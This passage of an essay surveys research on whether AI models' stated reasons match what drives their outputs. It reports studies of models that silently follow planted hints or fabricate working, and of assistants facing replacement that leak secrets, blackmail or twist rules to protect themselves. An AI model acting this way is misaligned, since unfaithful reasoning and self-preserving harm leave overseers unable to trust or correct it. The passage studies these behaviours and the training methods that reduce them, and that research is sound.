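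When such models were trained in the usual way, the router weighted all the experts almost equally, and each expert was no more accurate than the average expert on the category of question its label named. When Wang and colleagues changed the training to reward specialisation, about 85% of the questions that most strongly called on an expert fell into one category, such as cooking or fiction, compared with 61% before. The experts also became about 5.6 percentage points more accurate than average on their own categories. So the weight given to a consideration can depend on the question, although recognising a question as being about cooking falls far short of knowing, as a nurse does, when fast breathing matters.

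### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To see how one representation leads to another, researchers need to trace a circuit, a set of connected features that together carry out a task. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method from Anthropic that replaces some of the hardest parts of a language model to interpret with a "cross-layer transcoder". This relative of the sparse autoencoder uses sparse features to imitate what those parts do. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word. Because the graph describes a substitute, they test it by suppressing or replacing features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

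Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorised association as well as the two-step inference.

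The relation objection is much weaker here. The fact that Dallas is in Texas supports the answer "Austin", and the model's representation of Texas played that same role in producing the answer. The connections between the active features showed this, which a list of those features would not have done.

Another example is closer to the nurse's judgement. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under the ribs and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. The findings had activated its features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the prompt didn't contain the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. A doctor would consider it respectable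 reasoning to go from the findings to the suspected diagnosis, and from there to the question.

The model added 36 and 59 in a less familiar way, using two routes at once. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other calculated from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the answer must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method justifies 95, but the model hadn't used it to get the answer.

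In the last example, the researchers asked for a calculation that included the cosine of a large number, which the model had no means of working out. The next step was to multiply by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and confirmed the user's answer. The graph showed that the computation had run backwards, from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication to the 0.8 that would make them fit. On the page, the working looked like an ordinary calculation. (Other researchers have tested how often written rationales mislead in this way, mostly without looking inside the model.)

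Attribution graphs have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't explain how the model's attention mechanism selects which earlier words to draw on, and that selection may be part of what makes one fact bear on another.

Circuits can contain the machine equivalent of motivating reasons, but even a perfect graph wouldn't show which of those reasons are good. A link between two features means that one contributed to the other by some measurable amount. The link from Texas to Austin is the same kind of link as the one from the user's 4 to the cosine of 0.8. Yet Texas supports the answer Austin, while the user's 4 doesn't support 0.8, because a cosine doesn't depend on what answer the user hopes for. Lindsey and colleagues could tell the difference from their own knowledge of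 geography and trigonometry.

### A log of reasons

Chalmers wants interpretability to come closer to the way people ordinarily talk about reasons. His proposal, propositional interpretability, describes a system by its attitudes to statements, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He allows looser equivalents for people who doubt that machines have beliefs. In this looser sense, even a thermostat represents one temperature and has another as its goal. He sets the challenge of "thought logging", keeping a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

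Chalmers describes an extension, reason logging, that would link an earlier entry to a later one whenever the first played a substantial role in forming the second. For a model trained on nurses' worry scores, the log might link "his breathing rate has doubled" to "he is deteriorating". It might instead link "someone has ordered an urgent blood test" to "he is deteriorating", which would expose the shortcut. Chalmers defines the links by influence, so an accurate log would also link the user's 4 to the invented cosine.

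No such system exists, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades. The closest approach he discusses is by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained separate probes for names and countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. They could recover statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" from the activity of a language model that had read a short story. The method recovers whole statements rather than only concepts, but it is limited to the kinds of statement the researchers chose beforehand.

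A sceptic may also ask whether there is a single correct log to write. Donald Davidson treated interpretation as working out what a person believes and wants from behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann's example of the lender shows how many accounts can then fit. David Lewis allowed his imaginary interpreter every physical fact about the person. Researchers who study a network have nearly that much information about it, which should help. A network that refuses loans by estimating the risk of default contains intermediate steps that a list of habits lacks, even if both refuse the same people. But internal evidence may not distinguish a lender who wants repayment from one who wants default and always blunders, since the same steps might fit both descriptions.

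### Do networks contain their own explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. Their "Explanatory View Hypothesis" is that a network contains implicit explanations of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up some regularity in its training data, which gives it an internal structure with, in principle, a shorter description than a list of all its outputs. They call the ideal description of that structure the "ur-explanation".

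This lets researchers distinguish two standards for an account of a model. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activity, layer by layer. For example, "add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens" is behaviourally faithful to a model that adds correctly, but it isn't explanatorily faithful to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which adds by different steps. Hoffman made a similar point when he called his formulas for clinicians' verdicts paramorphic, but he had no way to compare the formulas' steps with the clinicians' own.

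Williams and colleagues would dispute the idea of a single ideal description. Biologists study the same animal as a system of organs, as cells or as molecules, and none of these levels is the true one. If networks can also be described at several levels, "it favoured the longer answer" and a map of several hundred small features could both accurately explain the same score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that the ur-explanation is unique, admit that their whole programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the methods successful networks learn. They accept that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb.

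The hypothesis, if true, means only that something inside the network explains the output and that a person could come to understand it. That explanation might be a good inference, like the one about pre-eclampsia, or a rule that longer answers get higher scores.

### Reasons that are hard to see

A model may also depend on a consideration that barely shows up in its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report two features of an input made up of 32 yes-or-no values. The easy feature was one of the values, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other values were "yes", which requires checking all four. Each feature determined one output, and the networks learned to report both perfectly.

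Yet Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the networks' activity in the last layer before the output, while the hard feature accounted for only about 5%. When the researchers plotted the activity along the two directions in which it varied most, the points formed two clusters based on the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network was doing something very simple.

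A feature that accounts for little of the variance in a model's activity can affect its output as much as one that accounts for most of it. Suppose that length shifts a reward model's activity by 3 units up or down, and relevance to the question shifts it by 1 unit in a different direction. The variances are 9 and 1, so length accounts for 90% of the total. If the final layer multiplies length by 1 and relevance by 3, each moves the score by 3. The same arithmetic ought to affect sparse autoencoders, although Lampinen and colleagues did not base their case on them. Training an autoencoder penalises the squared error of its reconstruction, so leaving out length would add nine times as much error as leaving out relevance.

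The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training a network on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways, which can spread its traces over several directions. Rarity has a similar effect, as a feature present in 10% of the training cases took up less of the activity than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

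This makes reasons harder to find. The sixth condition of Bench-Capon's benefit, which reverses the distance rule for out-patients, has the same form as the hard feature, but with two values instead of four. A network that had mastered it might still represent it only weakly compared with a simple condition such as marriage. Whether an argument answers the question is also much harder to compute than its length, and some decisive considerations, such as a drug allergy, are rare.

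Lampinen and colleagues discuss the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation is correct, but the intermediate numbers look like noise to anyone without the key. Reward models are presumably far less obscure. Still, a researcher who finds signs that a reward model represents length, but none that it represents relevance, shouldn't yet conclude that relevance plays no part. To test this, she could train a probe for relevance and alter the activity it detects, or make an answer less relevant without changing its length and see whether the score falls.

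## Are the reasons a language model states the judges' reasons, or its own?

A generative reward model writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, but these may differ from the annotator's reasons or from what determined the model's verdict, so we may still need to infer both. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A because answer B gets a date wrong, and a model also chooses A and cites the date. The model may favour whichever answer comes first, and would have found something to praise in B if B had come first. Another model might choose A because it is longer, and say so. Its rationale would be accurate about its own verdict but unrelated to the annotator's reason.

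Researchers test separately whether a model's stated reasons match the judges' and whether they are the model's own. Rationale consistency is the share of the judges' stated reasons that also appear in the model's rationale, and measuring it only requires comparing texts. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale describes what produced the model's output, and measuring it requires evidence about what influenced the model.

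### Counting shared reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured rationale consistency with HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare two answers and explain their preference in writing. GPT-5, a language model, split the explanations for 1,000 comparisons into single points, three to seven per comparison. The tested models then judged the same answers, listing a fixed number of reasons (five, for example) before the verdict. Another language model scored how well each of these reasons matched each human point on a scale from 0 to 1. A full match scored 1, and a point that was missing, contradicted or only vaguely touched on scored 0.

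Each of the model's reasons could count towards only one human point. Otherwise a sweeping remark such as "B follows the instructions better" might have earned credit for several. Let H be the number of human points in a comparison, and S the highest total score that any one-to-one pairing gives. Over N comparisons,

rationale consistency = (1/N) × [S₁/H₁ + S₂/H₂ + … + S_N/H_N].

If people made four points, and the model fully matched two and slightly touched on a third (scored 0.25), that comparison would contribute 2.25/4, or about 0.56.

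The best of the 19 models scored only around 0.4 on rationale consistency. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini agreed with people's verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

One of the comparisons illustrates this gap. A user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, on the theme of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A was four slogans with hashtags. Answer B was three labelled options with emoji, under a heading that described them as fewer than 100 characters. People preferred B. They criticised A for not naming the product, using hashtags and exceeding the limit, and B for leaving out playing in advance.

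Both models chose B. The rationale from o3-mini was that B mentioned the limit, used appealing emoji and labelled its options clearly. None of these reasons matched the four human points. The rationale from o3 was that A was too long and didn't name the product, and that B dropped the "in advance" idea but kept to the more important constraints. These reasons matched three of the four human points.

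Wang, Liu and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" for cases like o3-mini's, where a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety the phrase usually refers to a model that behaves well in order to mislead its developers, and nothing suggests that o3-mini was misleading anyone. If the emoji and the labels led it to favour B, its rationale was faithful, and the rationale scored zero because people gave different reasons.

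### Why guessing is easy

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found many more right verdicts with poor reasons. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points differed too much from those in the human critique. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the right answer, its critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases, compared with 44.24% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. But on mathematics problems, models hardly ever gave correct answers with invalid working.

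The difference comes from the number of possible answers. Suppose a model has sound grounds for 60 verdicts out of 100 and guesses the other 40. With two possible answers, about 20 of the guesses will be right, so about 20 of its 80 correct verdicts (25%) have no sound reasoning behind them. If the answer were a whole number from 1 to 1,000, all 40 guesses would probably be wrong.

A judge that guesses between two options should be right about as often as it is wrong, so its errors give a rough estimate of how many of its correct verdicts were lucky guesses. Gemini chose correctly in about 82% of HelpSteer3 comparisons. If all of its errors were unlucky guesses, another 18% of its verdicts would have been lucky guesses, or 22% of its correct verdicts. The measured 26.10% is a little higher, perhaps because models don't guess at random. A model that falls back on a cue such as length will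 be right more often than chance, but still without a good reason.

If training rewards a model only for correct verdicts, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful comparison, and training strengthens whichever process produced the verdict.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two versions of the same model. In both, the model judged each pair several times, and training made the better-rewarded judgements more likely. One version earned a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. For the other version they used

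reward = (score for reasons) × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0).

The score for reasons is higher if the reasons that match human points come early in the model's list. It is based on the share of matching reasons among those listed up to and including each match. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points. With four human points and matches in first and third place, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. With matches in first and second place, it is (1/1 + 2/2)/4, or 0.5.

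The table gives rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 and on a set of creative-writing comparisons that other people had annotated.

| | Before training | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only verdicts made the reasons worse. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total, as if the model had chosen an answer first and justified it afterwards. Rewarding reasons as well almost eliminated such reasons and also improved the verdicts. The larger of the two models trained this way scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, two tests of judging ability, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for its counterpart trained on verdicts alone. On creative writing, however, rationale consistency ended only 1.4 points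 above where it started. Much of what the model learned may have been specific to the kinds of reasons HelpSteer3's annotators write.

Wang, Wang and colleagues got similar results by rewarding critiques that resembled human ones. This reward raised their smaller model's average accuracy on seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The critiques also became more specific, with words like "incorrect" and "unrelated" appearing more often, whereas the model rewarded only for verdicts relied on words like "comprehensive" and "clear".

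Wang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The model learned to write the kind of reasons people write, but it did not base its verdicts on them, and its verdicts were inconsistent with the reasons it gave. Multiplying the two rewards discourages such contradictions, but a model could still reach its verdict in some other way and add suitable reasons, so high rationale consistency is not evidence of faithfulness.

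### How good are the human reasons?

The human rationales may themselves be a poor standard for judging a model's reasons. If HelpSteer3's annotators made up their reasons after making their judgements, as the shoppers did with the stockings, a model could score well just by producing the same plausible explanations.

The lists of human points are incomplete. GPT-5 was instructed to keep only specific criticisms and drop vague or conflicting comments, so if an annotator found one answer more moving, the list would omit it. In one comparison, the user had claimed that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. One of the three evaluators remarked that Hurd's first name was Douglas, which might well explain the user's confusion, but GPT-5 discarded the remark as extraneous. A model that made the same point would have got no credit for it. Each list also merges three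 people's comments, so it may not represent what any one of them thought, like the majority's verdict in the doctrinal paradox.

Even the advertising example is ambiguous, because the user's "count limit 100" could have meant words, in which case A is well within it. If it meant characters, three of A's four slogans exceed it, but only because of their hashtags.

The formula leaves out any reason that matches no human point, however good it is, and a model that can list only five reasons cannot match seven points. A score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of a model's reasons are bad. A second person might not score much higher, since annotators in LiveNLI who chose the same label often reasoned differently.

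Comparisons between models are harder to dismiss. The lists were the same for o3 and o3-mini, and anyone can check many of the points on them, such as whether answer A contains the word "Tips", regardless of what influenced the annotator who noticed it. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that a different language model gave almost the same scores when it did the matching (R² = 0.983), though the two models could share a mistake. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models' assessments of rationales for human-rights cases with a legal expert's and found that agreement was mostly no better than fair, but its sample of 30 documents was too small for that result to be reliable.

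Stated reasons are also difficult to assess without human reasons to compare them with. Wang, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques as sound or flawed, then asked language models to do the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them 73% of the time when it assessed a critique directly, but 92% when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports a similar weakness when models judged explanations of why a request was refused. The researchers could check these explanations exactly. Three language models rated 84% to 89% of them as correct, but their ratings distinguished true reasons from false ones barely better than chance. Two of the three did much better when asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved.

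The objection therefore shows that a high rationale consistency score does not mean the model has recovered the annotators' motivating reasons. It weakens much less the claim that higher-scoring models find more of the considerations that bear on the verdict. Those considerations are more useful than the annotators' motivating reasons to someone who wants to justify a verdict.

### Planting a reason

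Anthropic's researchers needed attribution graphs to discover that Claude 3.5 Haiku hadn't actually carried the 1. Most tests of faithfulness take less work and resemble the comparison of neat and untidy essays. Researchers add something that changes the model's answer, then check whether its written reasoning mentions the addition.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) asked models each multiple-choice exam question twice, once as normal and once with a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switched to the professor's answer, another language model read its reasoning to see whether it described the cue's influence. One question was about which culture of temple-mound builders had lived mainly on maize and squash. Models normally chose the correct answer, "Mississippian". When the professor favoured "Hohokam",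 one response preferred Mississippian at first and then deferred to the professor. Another just stated that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds.

They were mainly interested in reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning at length, in what is called a chain of thought, before they answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of the switched cases, while DeepSeek's comparable model without this training did so in 7%. But the rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the right answers in a set of examples and one option in the real question, DeepSeek-R1 described the square's influence 25% of the time. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", each model explained its change of answer in about 0% of cases.

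In a few of the cases where a model switched its answer without mentioning the cue, the cue may not have influenced the switch. Models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason, compared with about 10% to 30% of the time when given a cue.

Chua and Evans suspected that the older models did poorly partly because developers had used reward models to score whole responses, including the reasoning. They had no access to the real reward models, so they asked GPT-4o to score responses instead. It strongly preferred responses that didn't mention the cue. This is understandable, because "the professor said so" looks like a worse argument than a confident statement about temple mounds, and the text alone doesn't show that the confident statement isn't the model's real reason.

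### The 2026 results

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Hints changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of them, depending on the model. Larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often. Across all models, the rate was 79.4% for hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% for the professor hint, and 35.5% for hints that claimed the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

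DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, whereas Chen and colleagues had reported 39% in 2025 for the same model and the same six kinds of hint. Young suggests that his more explicit wording, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the difference. The scoring method alone can also change the result. A language model that checked whether the answer depended on the hint found acknowledgements in 69.7% of Young's cases, while a procedure that began by searching for certain phrases found them in 82.6%. For the professor's hint, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%. The phrase search would count reasoning as an acknowledgement if it mentioned a professor but then presented the answer as an independent conclusion. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, though differences between models scored by the same method are still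 informative.

Whether people learn a model's reasons also depends on which part of the response they read. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before a short final answer, and many users see only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its chain of thought in 55.4% of them, only in the final answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. So in 67.2% of cases, someone who read only the final answer would not have learned about the hint. Safety researchers worry when the chain of thought omits what the model acted on, because that makes it less useful for catching misbehaviour.

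*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment closer to choice blindness. The researchers inserted a consideration into a model's reasoning, which led it to leave an expected item out of a list, and then asked why the item was missing. They sorted the replies by whether the model disclosed the inserted consideration, made up another reason or evaded the question. As the title indicates, the model usually did not disclose the consideration.

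### Leaving out a reason or making one up

A rationale can leave something out and still be true. If a nurse explains her rating of 4 by the patient's breathing and doesn't mention that a colleague was also worried, her account is incomplete, but the breathing may still have influenced her rating. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint experiments mistake this kind of incompleteness for unfaithfulness.

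They first reproduced the usual result, finding that in three small models at least 80% of the reasoning behind switched answers didn't acknowledge the hint. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots to see if the answer changed. It changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had affected some of the answers.

To measure how much, they separated the hint's direct effect from its effect through the reasoning. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning written without the hint and c_h the reasoning written with it. If p is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer,

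direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose p is 0.1 with no hint. If adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises p to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If leaving the hint out but supplying the reasoning it prompted raises p from 0.1 to 0.4, the indirect effect is 0.3. In the small models, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for the professor's hint on every set of questions, even though the reasoning contained no acknowledgement of the professor.

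This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning often affects its answer, but a reader may still be unable to tell what prompted the reasoning. The professor's hint may lead a model to write that the Hohokam built temple mounds, and that sentence may then lead it to answer "Hohokam". Nobody reading the sentence would guess that the model wrote it because of the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses to each question. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 responses acknowledged the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the model tends to abbreviate its reasoning, not misreport it. But if each response had only a 13% chance of acknowledging the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 did would still be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and people normally read only one response. With the other two hints, sampling more responses hardly raised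 the chance of an acknowledgement for the small models. The language model used to detect acknowledgements found only 31% of them, but the results of the other tests held up when the researchers left out every case in which the hint's words appeared.

Another paper supports their broader point that one test can't settle the matter. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes tests that alter the written reasoning from tests that remove the corresponding knowledge from the model's weights. It finds that the two kinds of faithfulness these tests measure are related, but asymmetrically.

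### Testing a judge's reasons

These experiments mostly use exam questions, but the same method works for verdicts. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026) gave language models two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software, and asked which was better and why. They kept the summaries the same but varied the labels, which could be correct, swapped, missing or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted substantially with the labels. The shift was much smaller when the model first had to write notes on each summary, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes without changing the notes.

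Stability of this kind is valuable, but it is different from faithfulness. A judge that ignored every label could still choose a summary because it was longer and then praise its accuracy. A judge that chose a summary because of its badge, and said so, would be unstable but faithful.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test that needs no planted hint. Researchers change the factors the model gave as decisive in its reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For the advertisements, they could add the name "Tips" to answer A, shorten its slogans and ask o3 to compare the answers again. For o3-mini, they could remove the emoji and the labels from answer B. If o3 still preferred B just as strongly and o3-mini switched to A, o3-mini's explanation would be the more faithful one, even though it matched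 none of the human reasons.

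## Does training on reasons preserve them?

A model trained only on verdicts has to infer reasons for them, but developers can also include reasons in the training. Wang, Liu and colleagues did this indirectly by rewarding a model for making the same points as human judges. Other researchers tag each preference with the annotator's reason, or use a justification to adjust the strength of the label. Developers can also train language models on written explanations, or on documents that set out the principles behind a rule.

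Several studies from 2026 found that models trained on reasons behave better in unfamiliar situations, but it is much less clear whether this is because they have learned the reasons.

### Ticking a box for why

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) used tags to teach a simulated robot to drive across open ground. Annotators watched pairs of clips of the robot driving round obstacles to a goal, chose the better clip, and ticked reasons for the choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". The researchers collected 350 of these comparisons and trained a small reward model on 90% of them.

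The reward model takes in measurements such as the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle and passes them through a hidden layer. Two outputs draw on that layer. One is the score, which the model learns from the choices in the usual Bradley-Terry way, and the other is an estimate of which reasons the annotator ticked. Training minimises the errors on both, plus a penalty on scores that are very large or that jump about from moment to moment:

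loss = error on choices + 0.2 × error on reasons + 0.001 × penalty

The second term makes the gradient depend on the reasons that annotators tick. If they keep ticking "safe clearance", training pushes the hidden layer to encode clearance, and the score can then depend on it. However, nothing forces the score to depend on clearance, and the robot receives only the score when it later learns to drive.

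Three annotators compared the resulting routes without knowing which reward model had been used for each. The table shows the share of comparisons in which they preferred each model's routes, for two weightings of the learned score in the robot's training.

| The reward model learned from | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and tags | 65.4% | 66.6% |
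| Choices and the penalty | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices, tags and the penalty | 67.2% | 80.0% |

The tags made a large difference by themselves. But the penalty, which contains no information about anybody's reasons, did about as well at the lower setting and better at the higher one. Adding tags to the penalty didn't improve the results further. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is a strong alternative. Perhaps the tags mostly helped by keeping a small network from fitting the quirks of 315 comparisons. Shuffling the tags among the comparisons would test this. If shuffled tags helped as much as real ones, the improvement could not be due to their content.

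### A reason that becomes a number

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, put the reason into the label. Their program learned to drive a car round a track in a video game. When comparing two clips, a person first said whether each was safe, meaning that the car stayed off the grass. If only one was safe, that clip was preferred and the label was 1. If both were safe, the person chose the better one, perhaps because the car got further, and the label was 0.75. The label was 0.5 if both clips were unsafe or if they were equally good.

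An ordinary preference has a label of 0.75, which works like a three-to-one vote among annotators, so training stops widening the gap between the two scores at about 1.1. A safety label is 1, so training keeps widening the gap indefinitely. The safety label also has a stronger effect from the start, because when the model is undecided and predicts 0.5, the gradient on the gap has a magnitude of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary preference.

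Annotators took only slightly longer when they gave justifications, averaging 7.9 seconds per comparison instead of 7.4. The car trained with justifications spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences. It slowed down for corners and covered less ground, which Kazantzidis and colleagues consider a sensible trade-off in a city centre but not in a race.

Some of the benefit may have come from the reliability of safety judgements. When a second person labelled the same clips, the two labellers disagreed on about 2% of the comparisons that involved an unsafe clip, but on 23% of the others. Giving more weight to the labels people agree on should help regardless of the reasons behind them.

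The reward model receives the reason only as a weight. In a harder version of the game, with potholes and other cars, each hazard had its own weight. With a weight of 0.95 for grass and 1 for potholes, the car learned to avoid potholes even if it had to drive on the grass. If both weights are 1, the label doesn't show which hazard the losing car hit, and the reward model has to infer this from the images.

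The reward model seems to have relied partly on colour. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but much worse when they changed both. They suspect that the model had learned to associate grey with where the car should be and green with what it should avoid. The person who marked a clip as unsafe had objected to the car leaving the road, and would have done so whatever the colour of the grass.

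### Two explanations for the same cheese

Language models can learn reasons as text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic write documents, known as model specs or constitutions, that set out how their chatbots should behave. They then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example conversations in which it follows the document. Many different reasons could explain the behaviour in these examples.

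Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had a language model write many documents discussing the spec and the reasons for it. They trained the new model on these documents before fine-tuning it on example conversations.

In their first experiment, they gave two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. The first copy's documents explained a preference for cream cheese over Brie by affordability, and the second copy's explained it by pro-American values. Both copies then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy tended to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

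As in Bench-Capon's benefit cases, the training examples fitted more than one rule. Here the documents decided which one the model learned.

Models that had read the documents without training on the cheese conversations showed the wider preferences less often, so reading a great deal about affordability does not fully explain those preferences. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a news report on the work, the documents also had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, rather than just mention both. This is the best evidence in the study that the connection between a reason and a verdict made a difference.

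### An assistant about to be replaced

Li and colleagues then tried a case with more at stake. A model works as a company's email assistant and reads in the messages that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking company secrets. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort an agent's judgement, and why an agent with limited knowledge should be wary of thinking that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary single exchanges, very unlike the test.

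The table shows how often two models acted harmfully, averaged over several such tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which a model learns to reason about its developer's rules before answering. Li and colleagues reproduced only the stage in which the model imitates examples.

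Both methods taught the models reasons, so the difference between 48% and 5% reflects where those reasons appeared. One model saw them only while answering particular questions, while the other had also read 41 million tokens of documents about them. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result.

The advantage also narrowed with more fine-tuning. Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. The combined method did better throughout than the same fine-tuning without documents, and it needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to reach a given result, not counting the documents. But with the most examples, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero harmful behaviour when trained on written reasoning alone. The two methods may have become equally good, or the test may have become too easy to show a difference.

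### Explain the rule or add another?

Some developers prefer to give a model clear rules, while others prefer to teach it values it can use to work out what to do. To compare these approaches, Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five core rules. The first only stated the rules, and the second also explained the values behind them. The third divided each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second. They used the same amount of training text for each spec.

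Both additions reduced harmful behaviour. They differed more in their effect on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a rule to excuse harm the rule was supposed to prevent. The Decoder gives the example of a model that is told to avoid irreversible actions and counts its own deletion as one. With bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused rules in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced the figure to 12%, and explanations to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

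MYCIN's tetracycline rule would lead us to expect this result, since someone who knows only the rule's wording can't tell which exceptions are legitimate. If a model has learned that a rule about irreversible actions is there to protect people, it is less able to use the rule to protect itself. But the explanation may also work like one very well-chosen subrule, because explaining what a rule is for often involves stating or implying what it isn't for. Li and colleagues matched the length of the two longer specs, but it is hard to match how directly each one rules out a particular excuse.

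They also found the misuse by reading the models' written reasoning, and models do not always write down what influenced them. An explained rule might have taught a model not to write the excuse. This can't fully explain the drop from 20% to 2%, since harmful actions fell as well, but the drop may overstate how much the model's way of deciding changed.

### Teaching Claude why

In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop the company's chatbot, Claude, from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios, sabotaging research, or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of tests.

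The researchers began with about 10,000 examples of Claude behaving well in similar scenarios. To make a second set, they added an instruction telling Claude to think carefully, admit uncertainty, be open, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. They removed the instruction before training, so only its effect on the answers remained. These answers were more likely to discuss Claude's ethics and values. In a third, quite different set, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and Claude only had to give it.

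| Training examples | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|
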